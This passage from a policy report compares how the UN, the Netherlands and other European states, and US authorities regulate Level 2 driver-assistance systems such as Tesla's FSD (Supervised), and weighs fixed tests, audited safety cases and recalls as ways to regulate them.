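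GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) records a January meeting at which China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. China was developing its own national standard for supervised systems. Norway asked a similar question and warned that the new permissions might bring supervised systems too close to automated ones. The chair of the drafting group replied that each set of amendments adds new uses and is not meant to correct safety problems in earlier versions.

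Norway's concern is well founded because the new permissions could increase automation complacency. Stricter monitoring may offset this, but authorities would need data from ordinary owners to know whether it does.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW gave Tesla's FSD (Supervised) a provisional approval, valid in the Netherlands, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026). RDW used Article 39 of the European Union's approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology that doesn't comply with existing rules. Ford's BlueCruise had already received approval under the same article.

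RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes an assessment lasting more than 18 months. RDW carried out over 1,000 test runs, checked how Tesla collected its data and used records from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe. It concluded that strict driver monitoring makes the system at least as safe as other driver assistance. It also required monthly reports instead of yearly ones.

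By the time of that statement, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres using the system in the Netherlands without any "relevant incidents". If RDW counts every serious collision as relevant, the rule of three puts the rate of serious collisions below about one per 8 million kilometres, or 5 million miles. This is encouraging, especially because ordinary owners drove the cars. But 24 million kilometres is only about 15 million miles, a twentieth of the distance needed to show a death rate below one per 100 million miles.

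The evidence behind the approval is weaker. The News' *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* summarises a Reuters investigation, which reported that Tesla had compared cars supervised by its own professional engineers with cars driven by ordinary owners. The FSD sample was too small to compare crash rates, so Tesla used substitutes such as hard braking and horn use. Some researchers Reuters interviewed called these poor indicators of crash danger.

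Other countries can recognise the Dutch approval individually. Belgium did so in June after a shortened test phase, because RDW had shared all its test data, according to electrive's *Tesla secures first European approval for ‘FSD (Supervised)’ driver assistance system* (2026). Cook reports in *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote* that by late November Italy had become the twelfth European country to allow the system. Cook also mentions Belgian testing in which the system sped through 30 km/h zones and attempted to pass cyclists illegally.

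EU-wide approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population (UNN, *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU*). Germany's transport minister supports approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*), while Sweden is among the countries concerned about speeding (Yeniçağ, *Tesla'nın AB'den beklediği onay oylaması ertelendi*). The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objects that a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving in cities on the basis of one country's approval. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote.

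In the meantime, Tesla has cut the margin by which the system can exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, according to Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. This lowers the maximum in a 30 km/h zone from 45 km/h to 33 km/h and removes a setting that made misuse more dangerous. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving, which may give new owners a more accurate first impression of it. RDW says the new name will appear on the car's display and in its manual.

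### Self-certification in the United States

Under US law, a manufacturer certifies that its cars meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve them before sale. The agency can test cars afterwards, investigate possible defects and order recalls. Because no federal standard covers Level 2 systems, a manufacturer can sell a car that steers itself without first showing NHTSA how the system monitors the driver or where it works.

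State laws rarely fill this gap. Koopman notes that many of them regulate only Levels 3, 4 and 5. A company can avoid these laws by having a person supervise the car and labeling it Level 2, which he calls the "Level 2 loophole". The supervisor might be watching several cars from a remote office. Koopman wants states to regulate advanced Level 2 cars that are easily confused with driverless ones, along with any car that someone can control remotely.

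After investigating the two Ford crashes, the NTSB recommended in April 2026 that the Department of Transportation issue comprehensive guidelines for Level 2 systems. The guidelines would cover how automation works with emergency braking, speed assistance and driver monitoring, how its design keeps drivers engaged, how to reduce complacency and misuse, and how fast the automation should be able to drive. The NTSB asked for a reply by 13 July.

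The NTSB can investigate and recommend, but it can't make rules. Guidelines from the department would not bind manufacturers either. The NTSB's separate recommendations to NHTSA matter more because they call for mandatory driver monitoring, data recording and automatic crash notification in new Level 2 cars. None of the proposals covers driver training, loss of skill or maintenance.

The NTSB had asked for some of this before. In the same letters, it closed three 2017 recommendations on recording and reporting data from automated cars, and classed the government's response to each as unacceptable. In September 2026, after 43 Tesla drivers had been filmed asleep, a congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*).

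The table compares what each set of rules requires for a Level 2 car. It omits UL 4600, which does not cover Level 2. The US column covers duties that apply without an investigation.

| Hazard | ISO 26262 (voluntary) | UN Regulation 171 | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified supervisors | Absent: assumes a capable driver | Partly covered: clear information, but no training or test | Absent |
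| Loss of skill | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Misuse | Partly covered: only in combination with a malfunction | Required: monitoring of hands and eyes, and measures against foreseeable misuse | Absent |
| Evasion of driver monitoring | Absent | Partly covered: a general duty to guard against misuse and tampering | Absent |
| Poor maintenance | Partly covered: servicing instructions for safety-related parts | Partly covered: the car must detect sensor faults | Partly covered: manufacturers must remedy known safety defects |
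| Driving outside the domain | Absent, unless a part malfunctions | Partly covered: the car must aim to detect its boundaries | Absent |

### Tests, safety cases or recalls

Fixed tests are clear and hard to dispute. They hold every manufacturer to the same threshold and let buyers compare results. They work best where engineers can measure the danger directly, such as by timing how long a driver looks away. But a company can design its car to pass a test without making it much safer, and committees write tests only for hazards they already know about. UN Regulation 171 was amended within about a year of taking effect, and Tesla's system still needed an exemption.

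An audited safety case is more flexible because the manufacturer has to explain how its own design deals with each hazard, including those for which nobody has written a test. Its value depends on whether the auditor has the skill and independence to reject a weak argument. It is also hard for outsiders to check. RDW says it can't always release details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information. According to The News, emails obtained by Reuters show that Tesla disputed a €365,000 invoice from RDW and that RDW proposed a less thorough review. RDW says it assesses all manufacturers objectively and independently.

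Supporters of recalls and lawsuits can argue that these remedies respond to actual harm and don't delay features that might save lives. A large verdict also gives companies a reason to fix problems that no regulator has noticed. But both are slow. Tesla recalled Autopilot more than seven years after the Williston crash, and the Key Largo jury reached its verdict more than six years after that crash. Investigators must also learn about a crash and obtain its data, which was difficult in both Ford cases.

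Recalls and liability are necessary because no approval process will catch every defect. But they are a poor substitute for evidence before sale, since people outside the car bear much of the risk while evidence of defects accumulates. It would be most sensible to use fixed tests for hazards with a measurable limit, such as speeding or a driver looking away, and an audited safety case for the rest.

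Loss of skill would need the most work, since none of the rules in the table covers it. Regulators could start by adding to the yearly reports that UN Regulation 171 already requires a measure of how well the same owners take over from the automation in their first and third years.
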